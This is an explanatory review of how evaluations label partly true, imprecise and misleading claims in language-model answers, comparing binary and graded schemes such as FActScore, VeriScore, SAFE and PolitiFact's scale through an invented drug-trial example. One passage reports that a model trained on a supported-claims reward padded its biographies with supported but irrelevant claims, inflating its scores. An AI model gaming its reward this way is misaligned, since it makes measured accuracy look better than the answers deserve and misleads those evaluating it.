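# Graded and Binary Labels for Partly True and Misleading Claims by Language Models

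## What is a partly true claim, and what does a label record?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make some factual errors when they answer questions. To measure how many, researchers have annotators check the claims in the answers. A claim is a statement that evidence can confirm or contradict. An annotator, who may be a person or, increasingly, another program, compares each claim with the evidence and chooses a label for it. The simplest choice is between "supported" and "unsupported", and the model's error rate is then the share of claims labeled "unsupported".

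A partly true claim may be accurate except for a date, accurate but rounded, or literally accurate but likely to leave the reader believing something false. A careful annotator could defend labeling such a claim either true or false, and the choice affects the error rate.

### How annotators check an answer

For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 170 model answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. A program split the answers into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information, and 1,913 of these were included in the data. Three professional annotators read the question and the whole answer, checked up to ten web pages per claim, and labelled the claim Supported, Refuted or, if the pages did not settle it, NotEnoughInfo. They also copied out the passage that had decided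 the label. In each refuted claim, they marked the smallest stretch of words whose correction would make the whole claim true. This mark records how much of the claim was wrong, which the label alone does not. One judgement took about three minutes, and a claim judged by all three annotators cost about $7.50.

The annotators judged 929 claims supported and 250 refuted, and found that the evidence did not settle another 559. The remaining 175 were opinions and other statements that nobody could check. Among the claims with a definite verdict, 21% were false. Counting the unsettled claims as errors too would raise that figure to 47%, so the error rate also depends on how unsettled claims are counted.

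Most current scoring follows FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023 and that *Factuality* (O'Connor, 2025) presents in a university course. It splits a model's biography of a person into atomic claims, gives each a binary label, and reports the percentage supported. In the worked example, two models write about the actress Bridget Moynahan, and one scores 66.7% and the other 10.0%. Earlier schemes, which labelled the whole answer, would have given both zero. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported material, which a single binary label per sentence cannot show.

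It also assumes that each unit is either true or false. *FactCorrector* (2026) makes the same assumption and gives the score as a formula, supported units divided by all units. *InFi-Check* (2026) observes that most fact-checking methods still treat factuality as binary. That is reasonable for "Moynahan is a model", but it is less clear how to label a statement that contains only one piece of information and is neither quite right nor quite wrong.

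### True of the world, or true to the source

An annotator has to know what to check a claim against before judging how true it is. Factual correctness is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a given text, such as the article a model was asked to summarise. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test set of model-written summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage with the words "water is odorless" is factually correct but unfaithful. *HalluLens* (2025) also distinguishes the two by the reference source used to check the text.

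The two standards are easy to confuse because annotators can use the same pair of labels for both and often call a failure on either one a "hallucination". In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested how much the confusion matters, using 900 model answers to questions that came with a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if any claim in it goes beyond the reference. Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable detail is false. For example, if the question is about the colour of a clear sky and the reference answer is "Blue", then "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails under the faithfulness rule but passes under the factual-correctness rule.

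The researchers' human annotator applied the factual-correctness rule. The researchers then gave the same answers to model judges, which are language models that assign the labels. In one set of 300 answers, the human had found 147 free of error. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 when told to apply the faithfulness rule and 40 when told to apply the factual-correctness rule, so most of the apparent errors came from the choice of rule.

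Faithfulness to a source doesn't guarantee truth either. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked medical answers against quotations from clinical guidelines. They warn that a fully supported claim may still be clinically wrong, for example because the guideline is out of date.

### Six claims about an invented drug trial

Suppose someone asks a model about a trial of tarvexin, an invented heart drug, and gets this answer: "The trial compared tarvexin with a placebo. Patients took the drug by injection. The trial enrolled 20,000 patients and ran in Spain and Italy from 2019 to 2022. Tarvexin halved heart attacks. Most patients had no side effects." Suppose also that the trial's record is complete and accurate, so a claim about the trial is factually correct exactly when it is faithful to the record. Any remaining difficulty comes from the claims themselves.

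| Claim | Trial record | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The trial compared tarvexin with a placebo | Placebo comparison | Plainly true |
| Patients took the drug by injection | Tablets | Plainly false |
| The trial enrolled 20,000 patients | 20,114 patients | Correct but imprecise |
| It ran in Spain and Italy from 2019 to 2022 | Spain and Italy, 2019 to 2021 | Mostly right |
| Tarvexin halved heart attacks | From 2 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 1,000 | True but misleading |
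| Most patients had no side effects | True, but the investigators stopped the trial early because a few patients suffered liver damage | Misleading by omission |

A claim is correct but imprecise when it states the truth less precisely than the evidence does. The figure of 20,000 is off by about half a percent, and few readers would call it an error, but programs sometimes do. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), the model judge Llama 3.3 labeled claims false if they involved any rounding, and the researchers had to change its instructions to allow for minor differences.

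A mostly right claim combines several pieces of information, most of them true and at least one false. Here, both countries and the starting year are correct, but the final year is wrong. Splitting the sentence into atomic claims would produce three true claims and one false one. It would not settle how to treat the false one, "the trial ended in 2022", which is off by only a year.

"Halved heart attacks" is a different sort of problem, because one in 1,000 is half of two in 1,000. But a reader who knows only that the drug halves heart attacks may well imagine a large benefit, when about 1,000 people would have to take it for one of them to avoid a heart attack. Such a claim is true but misleading, meaning that it is accurate but likely to give a false impression. Statisticians can remedy this by reporting the risk difference, which conveys a treatment's effect on an absolute scale (*Assessing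 covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials*, 2026). For tarvexin, the risk difference is a tenth of a percentage point.

Human authors write like this too. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a survey that found "spin", an overly favourable presentation of the results, in about 60% of the abstracts of published trials whose main result was not statistically significant. It also cites evidence from cancer trials that spin makes even expert readers more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial.

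The claim about side effects is misleading by omission, meaning that it is literally true but likely to leave a false belief because a relevant fact is missing. A reader would reasonably conclude that the drug is safe. People who evaluate medical summaries already look for this. *Faithful by Design* (2026) sets out six dimensions for judging model-written summaries of clinical trials. Only some concern whether the stated results are right, while others cover whether the summary leaves out outcomes, reports safety signals proportionately, or selectively emphasises favourable findings. The tarvexin answer could do badly on those even if every percentage were right.

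These last two kinds overlap. "Halved heart attacks" misleads because the answer leaves out how rare heart attacks were to begin with, and adding "from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000" mostly fixes the problem. A rough way to separate the two kinds is to ask what information the reader lacks. In the heart attack example, it is the size of the effect the claim describes, while in the side effects example it is a separate event the claim doesn't mention. Many real cases will fall in between. *RCMN* (2026), which tested models on misleading public messages, provides some evidence that the sorting is hard in practice. The models could often infer how readers would probably interpret a message, but were much less reliable at identifying the mechanism by which it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information or displaced context.

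The example also shows that a claim's distance from the truth is a poor guide to severity, meaning how much an error matters to a reader. The injection claim is false, but a patient would discover the mistake on opening the packet. The claim about side effects contains no false word, but it could lead someone to ignore the early signs of liver damage. Niwa and colleagues give each claim a second label for its importance to the question. Only about a quarter of their claims answered the question directly, so an unweighted error rate mostly describes the supplementary material. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) altered model answers to 6,733 queries so that each omitted or falsified key information. Existing metrics, which give every claim the same weight, tended to be insensitive to these changes.

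### Scales, merging and agreement

Offering annotators three labels does not by itself produce a graded scale, because the labels may form a nominal scale, a set of categories with no order, like blood groups. An ordered scale ranks its categories without fixing how far apart they are. "Full support", "partial support" and "no support" form an ordered scale, as do newspaper fact-checkers' truth scales, which have ratings between true and false.

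In the label set Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo, the third label describes the state of the evidence, not a degree of truth between the other two. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its model judge to use "insufficient" both when the evidence does not mention the subject and when it addresses the claim only partially. A claim that the evidence half confirms therefore gets the same label as a claim for which no evidence was found.

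Researchers can merge the levels of an ordered scale into coarser labels after the annotators have finished. The number of errors can depend heavily on whether they merge "partial" with "none" or with "full". Suppose an annotator labels one of the six tarvexin claims "full", four "partial" and one "none". Under a strict rule, which treats a claim with any flaw as unsupported, five of the six are errors. Under a lenient rule, which accepts a claim if its main content is literally true, only one is an error.

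The gap can be just as wide with real data. Zhang and colleagues had a model judge how fully the quotations in medical answers supported the claims beside them. Of the 645 claims by Claude Opus 5 that came with at least one verbatim quotation, the judge rated 244 as fully supported, 399 as partially supported and 2 as unsupported. Counting partial support as no support gives a support rate of 37.8%, while counting it as support gives 99.7%. When the researchers had a model search the guideline sections that Claude had been given, it found full support for 316 of the 399 partially supported claims, so the problem was mostly that the answers quoted too little, not that the claims were partly false.

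An analyst can produce both figures by merging three-level labels, but can't recover the middle level from binary labels. This is a fairly strong reason to collect graded labels, provided that annotators can assign them consistently.

Researchers test consistency by having two or more annotators label the same items separately. The raw percentage of matching labels overstates their consistency, because some matches happen by chance. Two people who each marked nine claims in ten as supported, without reading any of them, would still agree on about four claims in five. An agreement coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the annotators had used each label just as often but assigned them at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In Valjakka and colleagues'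 study, two annotators gave the same binary label to 271 of 300 answers, or 90.3%, and kappa was 0.808.

The correction for chance matters when comparing scales, because chance matches usually become rarer as the number of labels grows. But even high corrected agreement does not show that the labels are right. If the goal is to measure factual correctness, two annotators who both apply the faithfulness rule may agree almost perfectly and still mislabel every true addition.

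The choice between binary and graded labels depends on how much binary labels hide and how consistently annotators can apply extra levels. How much they hide depends on how many claims are of the four difficult kinds, and on how far those claims move an error rate or change which model looks better. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that their own binary labels cannot capture severity or partial correctness. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that "supported or not" is too blunt for readers, but also worry about categories too fine for annotators to apply consistently. Bao and colleagues' work on summaries suggests that this worry is justified, since agreement among their annotators fell from an alpha of 0.679 with two categories to 0.58 with "questionable" as a third.

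## How do binary schemes label a partly true claim?

A binary scheme has no label for a partly true claim, so whoever writes the instructions must choose which of the two labels it gets. The tarvexin answer scores 1 out of 6 (17%) under the strict rule and 5 out of 6 (83%) under the lenient one. Half credit for each of the four difficult claims would give 3 out of 6 (50%).

All three figures are defensible. The strict score is the share of claims that a reader can repeat without correcting or adding anything, and the lenient score is roughly the share that aren't outright wrong. The 50% is the hardest to interpret, because rounding 20,114 lowers it as much as leaving out liver damage does.

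Most published schemes fall between the strict rule and the lenient one, because their designers were strict about some flaws and lenient about others. Readers can learn which flaws a scheme is strict about only by reading its instructions.

### The written rules

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) introduced AIS ("attributable to identified sources") as a test of faithfulness. An annotator first reads the model's output alone and decides whether it is understandable. The annotator then sees the source document and answers yes or no to whether it fully supports all of the information in the output. As a check, the annotator puts "according to the document" before the output and asks whether the resulting sentence is accurate.

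Annotators had to label an output "not fully attributable" if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail. In one worked example, a model dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904", while the source has only "1904". In another, a model credits six basketball players with four awards each, when the source gives four to two of them and three to the rest. Both outputs get this label.

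These instructions give nearly the same results as the strict rule when applied to the tarvexin claims one at a time. The claims about heart attacks and side effects fail for misleading wording and missing context, and the claim about places and dates fails because of its final year. The rounded 20,000 might pass, since "according to the record, the trial enrolled 20,000 patients" sounds fine, but an annotator might well call it a changed detail. So one or two of the six claims would pass. Rashkin and colleagues, however, labelled whole outputs, reasoning that one unsupported stretch of text makes the whole output unsupported. The tarvexin answer would therefore fail, even if the injection claim were its only flaw.

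A rule this strict rejects a lot of text that few people would call wrong. When the researchers had annotators check a news dataset's reference summaries, taken from journalists' highlights, only 54% of the understandable ones passed. One that failed said the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article didn't mention. The journalist probably assumed that readers of the sports pages already knew.

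A yes-or-no label also does not show how close the decision was. Five annotators judged each output, and the majority decided. Three of the five rejected an answer about awards given to Ann Veneman, because the source referred to her only as "she" and "Veneman". All five rejected an answer about the band The Verve that had no support in its source. Both answers received the same label. Rashkin and colleagues used yes-or-no questions to simplify a hard task, but they acknowledged that some applications might need finer measures and suggested that later users might separate unanimous cases from contested ones.

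VeriScore, which automatically checks long answers against Google Search results, is just as strict about wrong details but has no comparable rule about misleading ones. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) treat each claim as a set of parts. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." has three: that he founded the company, the year and the place. A claim is supported only if every part has supporting evidence and no evidence contradicts any part. The tarvexin claim about places and dates is therefore not supported, because one year is wrong. But the trial record supports every part of "tarvexin halved heart attacks" and of "most patients had no side effects", so both count as supported. Three or four of the six claims would be supported, depending on how the rounded number is judged.

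SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, came out the same year and is closer to the lenient rule. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the original version, according to *HalluLens*) splits the answer into claims, replaces words like "he" with names, drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest against search results. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) reprint a SAFE-style instruction from their own tests. Under this instruction, a document need not support a claim explicitly, as long as the claim is "strongly implied". The instruction doesn't mention missing context or misleading wording.

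They also wrote a stricter instruction, under which a claim fails if any information in it is missing from the document. On 159 benchmark items that the researchers had set aside as ambiguous, the OpenAI model o1 labelled about 86% as supported under the SAFE-style instruction and about 60% under the stricter one (both figures combine the percentages they report for each type of ambiguity). The comparison isn't clean, because the stricter instruction came with nine worked examples and the SAFE-style one with none. Still, such a large difference on the same claims, with the same judge, suggests that the labels for difficult claims depend heavily on the rule.

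*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. The researchers gave each statement a truth score between 0 and 1. To make the main results easier to read, they reduced these scores to two labels by applying a threshold, so that every score on one side of it became "true". They reported the original scores in an appendix.

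A threshold can hide differences between models. If the cut-off is 0.5, a model whose three answers score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 gets the same result as one whose answers score 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45, with two of the three labelled true. Their average scores are 0.65 and 0.52, and a reader would notice that the first model is usually right but occasionally badly wrong, while the second model's answers are all doubtful.

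TruthfulQA interprets its truth score as the probability that a statement is true, so the score doesn't quite measure partial truth either. A score of 0.6 might mean that a statement is mostly right or that nobody is sure whether it is right. An annotator who knew the tarvexin record would be certain that the drug halved heart attacks, and could reasonably give that claim a 1. The standard is so literal that a refusal such as "I don't know" counts as true, so TruthfulQA has to measure informativeness separately.

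These schemes are old for this field, but most are still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore that keeps its definition of a claim, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tests five ways of training models to be more accurate, one of which uses SAFE for its training signal. It runs VeriScore on FActScore's biography prompts, and it reuses all 817 TruthfulQA questions but replaces the truth scores with three grades from SimpleQA, a test of short answers. At least the definition from AIS is still used, since Seo and colleagues' two labels, "attributable" and "not attributable", follow it.

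### How three labels become two

Several of these binary schemes began with three labels. When Song and colleagues developed VeriScore, their annotators labeled 176 of 320 claims supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. A claim was inconclusive if some part of it had no evidence either way, or if the search results conflicted. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" label.

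Merging contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" label is understandable, but a reader could easily mistake the resulting 45% for an error rate. The evidence contradicted fewer than 3% of the claims. The researchers also checked 15 of the inconclusive claims more closely. They read the full web pages, whereas the scheme uses only the short extracts in the search results. This confirmed one claim, and two were too vague to check. Further searches on the other twelve found weak evidence against only one. Most of these claims could not be shown to be either true or false.

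Partly true claims fall into both of the categories that are merged. A claim with two supported parts is inconclusive if there is no evidence for its third part, and contradicted if the third part is wrong. After merging, the labels no longer distinguish these claims from each other or from claims with no truth in them.

The same thing happens when researchers pool existing test sets. Seo and colleagues drew on 14 of them, some with the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". To score everything on one scale, they counted "contradictory" as "not attributable", following an earlier collection that had supplied 11 of the 14 sets. They converted the models' verdicts in the same way, so a model would lose no points for calling a claim contradictory when the document merely didn't mention it.

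*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the split-and-count method for biographies described earlier, also has a third label. Annotators marked each atomic claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. For PerplexityAI, a search engine combined with a language model, 64.9% of labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", with the remaining 9.3% for questions it declined to answer. Its published score of 71.5% is about what one gets by dividing 64.9 by everything except the refusals, so irrelevant claims lowered the score just as unsupported ones did. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise the score to roughly 85%. The same change would raise ChatGPT's score only from 58% to about 65%, so PerplexityAI's lead would grow from 13 points to about 21.

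Some later metrics also count supported claims twice, once in precision and once in recall. If an answer contains C claims and S of them are supported, VeriScore and SAFE define precision as S/C and recall as S/K, capped at 1, where K is a target number of supported claims. Their score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2S/(C + K) when S is below K. With a target of 10, the tarvexin answer would score 12.5% under the strict rule and 62.5% under the lenient rule. The lenient score is still five times the strict one, but both are lower than before because the answer contains fewer than 10 claims. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on SAFE's own test set with a target of 64 claims and 66.4 with a target of 178.

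### Does splitting remove partial truth?

The main defence of binary labels is that partial truth arises when the unit being labelled is too big. A sentence can be half right, but splitting it further should eventually produce pieces that are each either right or wrong.

Min and colleagues used this argument against two alternatives. They objected to a "partial support" label because its definition is subjective and it can lead to low agreement, and to the strict rule, citing AIS as an example, because it gives no credit for partial support. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version of the method built on open models, repeats the point about avoiding subjective labels.

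To test the approach, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model broke each biography into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the resulting list, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group labelled each claim against Wikipedia, and each system's score was its average over the prompts it answered.

Splitting sentences into atomic claims helps with ChatGPT's many mixed sentences, because a strict label on the whole sentence would discard the supported part. In one example, a model listed three television shows as credits of the performer Ylona Garcia. Of eight atomic claims from that sentence, annotators found four supported, two unsupported and two irrelevant. The sentence gets some credit, and a reader can see which shows were wrong.

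Splitting also helps with part of the tarvexin answer, because it turns the claim about places and dates into four claims and isolates the one wrong date. But it can't separate a true part of "the trial enrolled 20,000 patients" from a false one, because that claim carries only one piece of information. The same is true of "Tarvexin halved heart attacks" and "most patients had no side effects", so splitting leaves them just as misleading.

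| How the answer is split | Number of claims | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six claims, as written | 6 | 17% | 83% |
| Places and dates separated | 9 | 44% | 78% |
| Three trivial claims added | 12 | 58% | 83% |

Separating the places and dates halves the gap between the two rules, from 67 points to 33. Part of the drop is real progress, because the mostly right claim no longer causes disagreement. Part of it comes from having more easy claims in the total, so the three claims that remain difficult now make up a third of the list.

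FActScore assumes that whether the source supports an atomic claim is "undebatable", which rules out partly true claims. Min and colleagues checked this assumption by giving a tenth of the biographies to two annotators each. The annotators gave the same label 96% of the time for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. About 70% of the disagreements came from debatable claims, and most of the rest were mistakes.

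The debatable claims resemble those in the tarvexin answer. One was "Chadwick Boseman was a producer", about an actor who had produced a single music video. Another was that a building was the first in Edmonton to receive a certificate for environmental design, when Wikipedia described it as the first to reach the certificate's gold level. A third was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. He held an early patent on the metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one about 40 years earlier. All three claims are already atomic, and splitting them further wouldn't settle any of them.

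If annotators disagreed on about 9% of claims and 70% of those were debatable, then they disagreed over a debatable claim in roughly 6% of all atomic claims. That is fairly low, and it supports Min and colleagues' view that such cases are rare in biographies. For other kinds of text, it should be treated as a low estimate for two reasons. First, the researchers chose biographies because they contain specific, objective facts, and they warn that the method is unsuitable for facts that are more nuanced or open to debate. Second, two annotators can agree about a partly true claim. If both accept "most patients had no side effects" because it is literally true, the disagreement rate does not include that claim.

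### The size of the pieces

A score based on splitting text into claims depends on how finely the text is split, which varies between schemes. FActScore splits text into single pieces of information, while Song and colleagues extract a single event or state together with "all necessary modifiers", such as times and places. They compared 200 claims from FActScore's biographies with 200 that their own method extracted from answers to everyday questions. FActScore's claims averaged 7 words and theirs 12, though part of the difference comes from the subject matter.

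How a scheme splits a mostly right sentence into claims can decide its score. FActScore would count the tarvexin sentence about places and dates as three supported claims out of four, or 75%. VeriScore would probably keep it as one claim with a wrong part and give it zero. The scores would differ even though both schemes use binary labels and would use the same facts from the record.

Splitting a sentence too finely can also inflate its score. In the Ylona Garcia sentence, only one of the three appearances was real, yet the annotators found four supported claims because they also counted that *ASAP* is a television show and what its initials stand for. Song and colleagues found the same problem in SAFE, which split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to its being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If only the last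 were false, the remark would score 75%. The bottom row of the tarvexin table adds three such claims (that tarvexin is a drug, that a trial took place and that it enrolled patients), and the strict score rises by 14 points although the answer hasn't changed.

SAFE has a filter for irrelevant claims, but it doesn't seem very reliable. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts with 211 claims, it removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant. Three annotators also compared SAFE's lists of claims, produced without the filter, with VeriScore's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore is Song and colleagues' own method, so they were testing a competitor.

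Padding is a more serious problem when developers train models on these scores. Amatya and colleagues describe a training method whose reward counts any supported claim as correct, even if it is irrelevant to the question. After training, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Removing such claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for all the methods that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source, the target number of claims or the model judge had a larger effect than any difference between the training methods.

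### True parts, false whole

The defence also depends on the assumption that a text is accurate if all of its pieces are. Suppose the model had written, "The investigators stopped the trial early because tarvexin halved heart attacks." The investigators did stop the trial early and tarvexin did halve heart attacks, but they stopped it because of the liver damage. A program that extracted only the two facts would mark both as supported and miss the sentence's only error, which is the reason it gives for stopping the trial.

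Song and colleagues found sentences in real model output that lose meaning when split into separate claims. In one, a model wrote that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory contributed to the reputation. In another, a model wrote that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent for when impeachment is appropriate, and the researchers saw no way to break this into smaller claims without losing essential context.

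Keeping such sentences whole isn't a good solution either, at least when the evidence comes from search results. The researchers examined 40 claims that VeriScore had marked as unsupported and found no direct evidence against any of them. The search results just didn't mention some part of the claim or the connection between its parts. So a scheme that splits sentences finely will tend to approve claims about causes and consequences without checking them, while one that splits coarsely will tend to reject them for lack of evidence, and a binary label won't show either problem.

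A statement can also combine true facts about different things. Suppose there had been a second, smaller tarvexin trial in Norway, and a model wrote that "the trial" took place in Norway and enrolled 20,114 patients. A program that checked the two claims separately could find evidence for both, one from each trial, even though neither trial fits the whole description. Chiang and Lee discuss this kind of failure, in which individually true atomic claims combine into a false whole, in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. Human annotators can also mix up subjects. Of the disagreements that Min and colleagues analysed, 5% involved two different entities, such as Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso.

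Splitting can also remove the words that made a claim true. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and replies that he was 25. On its own, "George Harrison was 25 years old" is neither true nor false, because it doesn't specify when. Their annotators therefore judge the full meaning of a reply in its conversation. FActScore's original splitter didn't preserve context, and produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game". This was harmless as long as annotators checked every claim against one person's Wikipedia page, but it became a problem once programs started using each claim as a search query. SAFE added its rewriting step for this reason, and VeriScore's extractor reads the neighbouring sentences.

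Judging each claim in context doesn't help when the answer omits a relevant fact. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It opens by calling her queen, then describes how she lost her place in the line of succession and was declared illegitimate, but doesn't explain how she regained her place and came to the throne. They count its precision as high and treat the omission as a matter of recall, which FActScore doesn't measure.

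## What do the middle levels of graded schemes mean?

Graded schemes have a middle level for partly true claims, which may be called "partially supported", "half true" or "inconclusive". Depending on the scheme, a middle level can mean that the evidence supports only part of a claim, that the claim is close to the truth, that its error is minor, or that the annotator cannot decide. A claim can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, but some schemes use a single level for several of them.

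### Part of the claim is supported

Annotators for *Where did you get that?* (2025) compared sentences from summaries with passages from the source. They chose "full support" if the passages backed all of the information in the sentence, and "partial support" if the passages backed some of it and lacked the rest. TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, also grades support in levels.

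In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made this idea an almost mechanical rule. They took sentences from Wikipedia and the web articles they cite, and used GPT-3.5 to split each sentence into smaller claims, three on average. An annotator who did not find full support for a smaller claim highlighted the words that the articles did not support. The claim counted as "not supported" if the annotator highlighted every word, and as "partially supported" if the annotator highlighted only some. The whole sentence was "supported" or "not supported" if all its smaller claims had that label, and "partially supported" in every other case.

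In the development set, 55% of whole sentences were partially supported, compared with 18% of the smaller claims split from them. Splitting therefore removed much of the partial support, as defenders of binary labels would expect, but not all of it. In a typical partially supported claim, about a quarter of the words lacked support. These shares don't describe Wikipedia in general, because the researchers kept only about one sentence in six and dropped, among others, sentences that a program could easily confirm.

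Agreement on the three levels was moderate, with an alpha of 0.62. Kamoi and colleagues settled most disagreements by majority vote. If two annotators chose "partially supported", two chose "not supported" and the fifth chose "supported", they labeled the claim partially supported, so a few of these labels reflect a split among the annotators. They discarded other claims without a majority as too subjective, which removed 12.5% of the development sentences. Annotators who agreed on the label often chose different evidence. They picked exactly the same evidence sentences 56% of the time when they agreed on "supported", compared with 34% for "partially supported".

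In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked experts in 32 fields to judge model answers to questions the experts had written themselves. For each claim, the expert rated the support from the cited source as "complete", "partial or incomplete" or "missing". Each claim was a whole sentence, because splitting sentences further would have cost much more, so "partial" could mean that the source supported all but one detail in a long sentence, or only one. The paper describes the same figures, 35% for medicine and 31% for law, once as incomplete attributions and once as unsupported claims. A reader who saw only the second description might think that about a third of the medical sentences had no evidence behind them.

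Partial support also leaves open whether the evidence contradicts the rest of the claim or just doesn't mention it. The instructions in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) separate these cases on a scale from -1 to 1. A score between 0 and 1 means the claim is partly supported and none of it is likely to be false. A score between -1 and 0 means the claim as a whole must be false, although parts of it are likely true. A score of 0 means the claim is equally likely to be true or false. The tarvexin claim about places and dates would score below 0 because its final year is wrong. It would therefore rank below a claim that the record doesn't mention, even though three of its four pieces are correct.

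### The claim is near the truth

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, rates politicians' statements on a six-level scale called the Truth-O-Meter. PolitiFact bases the scale on the idea that truth, especially in politics, isn't black and white, and that a statement can be half true "without being false". WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* gives the goal as reflecting the "relative accuracy" of a statement and lists these definitions:

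| Level | Definition of the statement |
|---|---|
| True | "accurate and there's nothing significant missing" |
| Mostly True | "accurate but needs clarification or additional information" |
| Half True | "partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context" |
| Mostly False | Partly true, but leaves out "critical facts that would give a different impression" |
| False | "not accurate" |
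| Pants on Fire | "not accurate and makes a ridiculous claim" |

The definitions of the three middle levels are mostly about missing information, although their names suggest distance from the truth. Mostly True and Mostly False differ largely in how much the missing facts would change a reader's impression. None of the definitions clearly covers a claim that is slightly wrong, such as one that misdates the end of a trial by a year. PolitiFact once defined a Half True statement as "accurate" and later changed this to "partially accurate". A literally true statement with a serious omission fitted the earlier definition well, but its place on the current scale is less obvious.

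The scale has no level for claims that nobody can settle, because PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker. A reporter recommends a rating, and at least two editors or senior reporters then decide on it together, so the process doesn't produce independent labels for measuring agreement.

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements and their PolitiFact ratings in a dataset called LIAR, which researchers still use to test programs that detect false claims. More than half of the statements have one of the three middle ratings. LIAR calls one of the levels "barely true", the name that Adair (2011) used in *Principles of PolitiFact Florida and the Truth-O-Meter* before PolitiFact renamed the level Mostly False.

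Some of LIAR's "half true" labels record a politician's partial change of position rather than the truth of a statement, because Wang merged PolitiFact's separate "half flip" ratings into "half true". He also read the journalists' reports for a sample of the ratings and decided whether he agreed. Agreement was high (kappa of 0.82), but he had read the journalists' reasoning, so it doesn't show that two people working separately would choose the same level. The best program in his tests picked the right level for 27% of statements, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common one. Its input included the statement and some facts about the speaker but no evidence, so we can't conclude much about the scale from its poor result.

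*Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) reduces the six labels to two, counting half-true statements as "real" and barely-true ones as "fake". Counting half-true statements as "fake" instead would have changed the label of at least 16% of the dataset.

### The error is minor

Some schemes grade errors by severity. OpenAI, for example, has separated major factual errors from minor ones. In Bao and colleagues' work on summaries, the "benign" label covers additions that a reader would accept or even welcome.

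A mostly supported claim can still contain a severe error. Suppose a model had written that patients took one tarvexin tablet every hour, when the record gives one every day. Only one word is wrong, but a patient who followed the claim would take 24 times the recorded dose.

*SemanticCite* (2025), a system for checking whether academic citations match their sources, mixes these meanings in one level. It defines a citation as partially supported if the source contains the core claim but the citing text leaves out "critical nuances" or important qualifications. It also lists "missing minor nuances" as a sign of partial support, and gives such citations medium confidence scores. The label could therefore mean that something critical is missing, that something minor is missing, or that the system's confidence is only moderate.

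*VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, keeps severity out of the support label. Annotators mark whether the cited excerpts support a claim (yes or no) and score the claim's potential for harm in a separate task. The hourly dose would get a "no" for support and presumably a high score for harm.

### The annotator cannot decide

Malaviya and colleagues also asked their experts whether every word of a claim was factually correct. The experts could answer "definitely correct", "probably correct", "unsure", "likely incorrect" or "definitely incorrect". These levels record the expert's confidence, not how much of the claim is true. An expert who knew that the tarvexin trial had ended in 2021 would have to call the claim about places and dates definitely incorrect, although most of it is right.

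The experts marked just over half of the claims as definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that this may be because it is hard to be confident about a claim after only a short time, a difficulty that comes from the task rather than the models. However, when they compared these labels with FActScore's, they counted "unsure" as incorrect, which treated the experts' doubt as model error.

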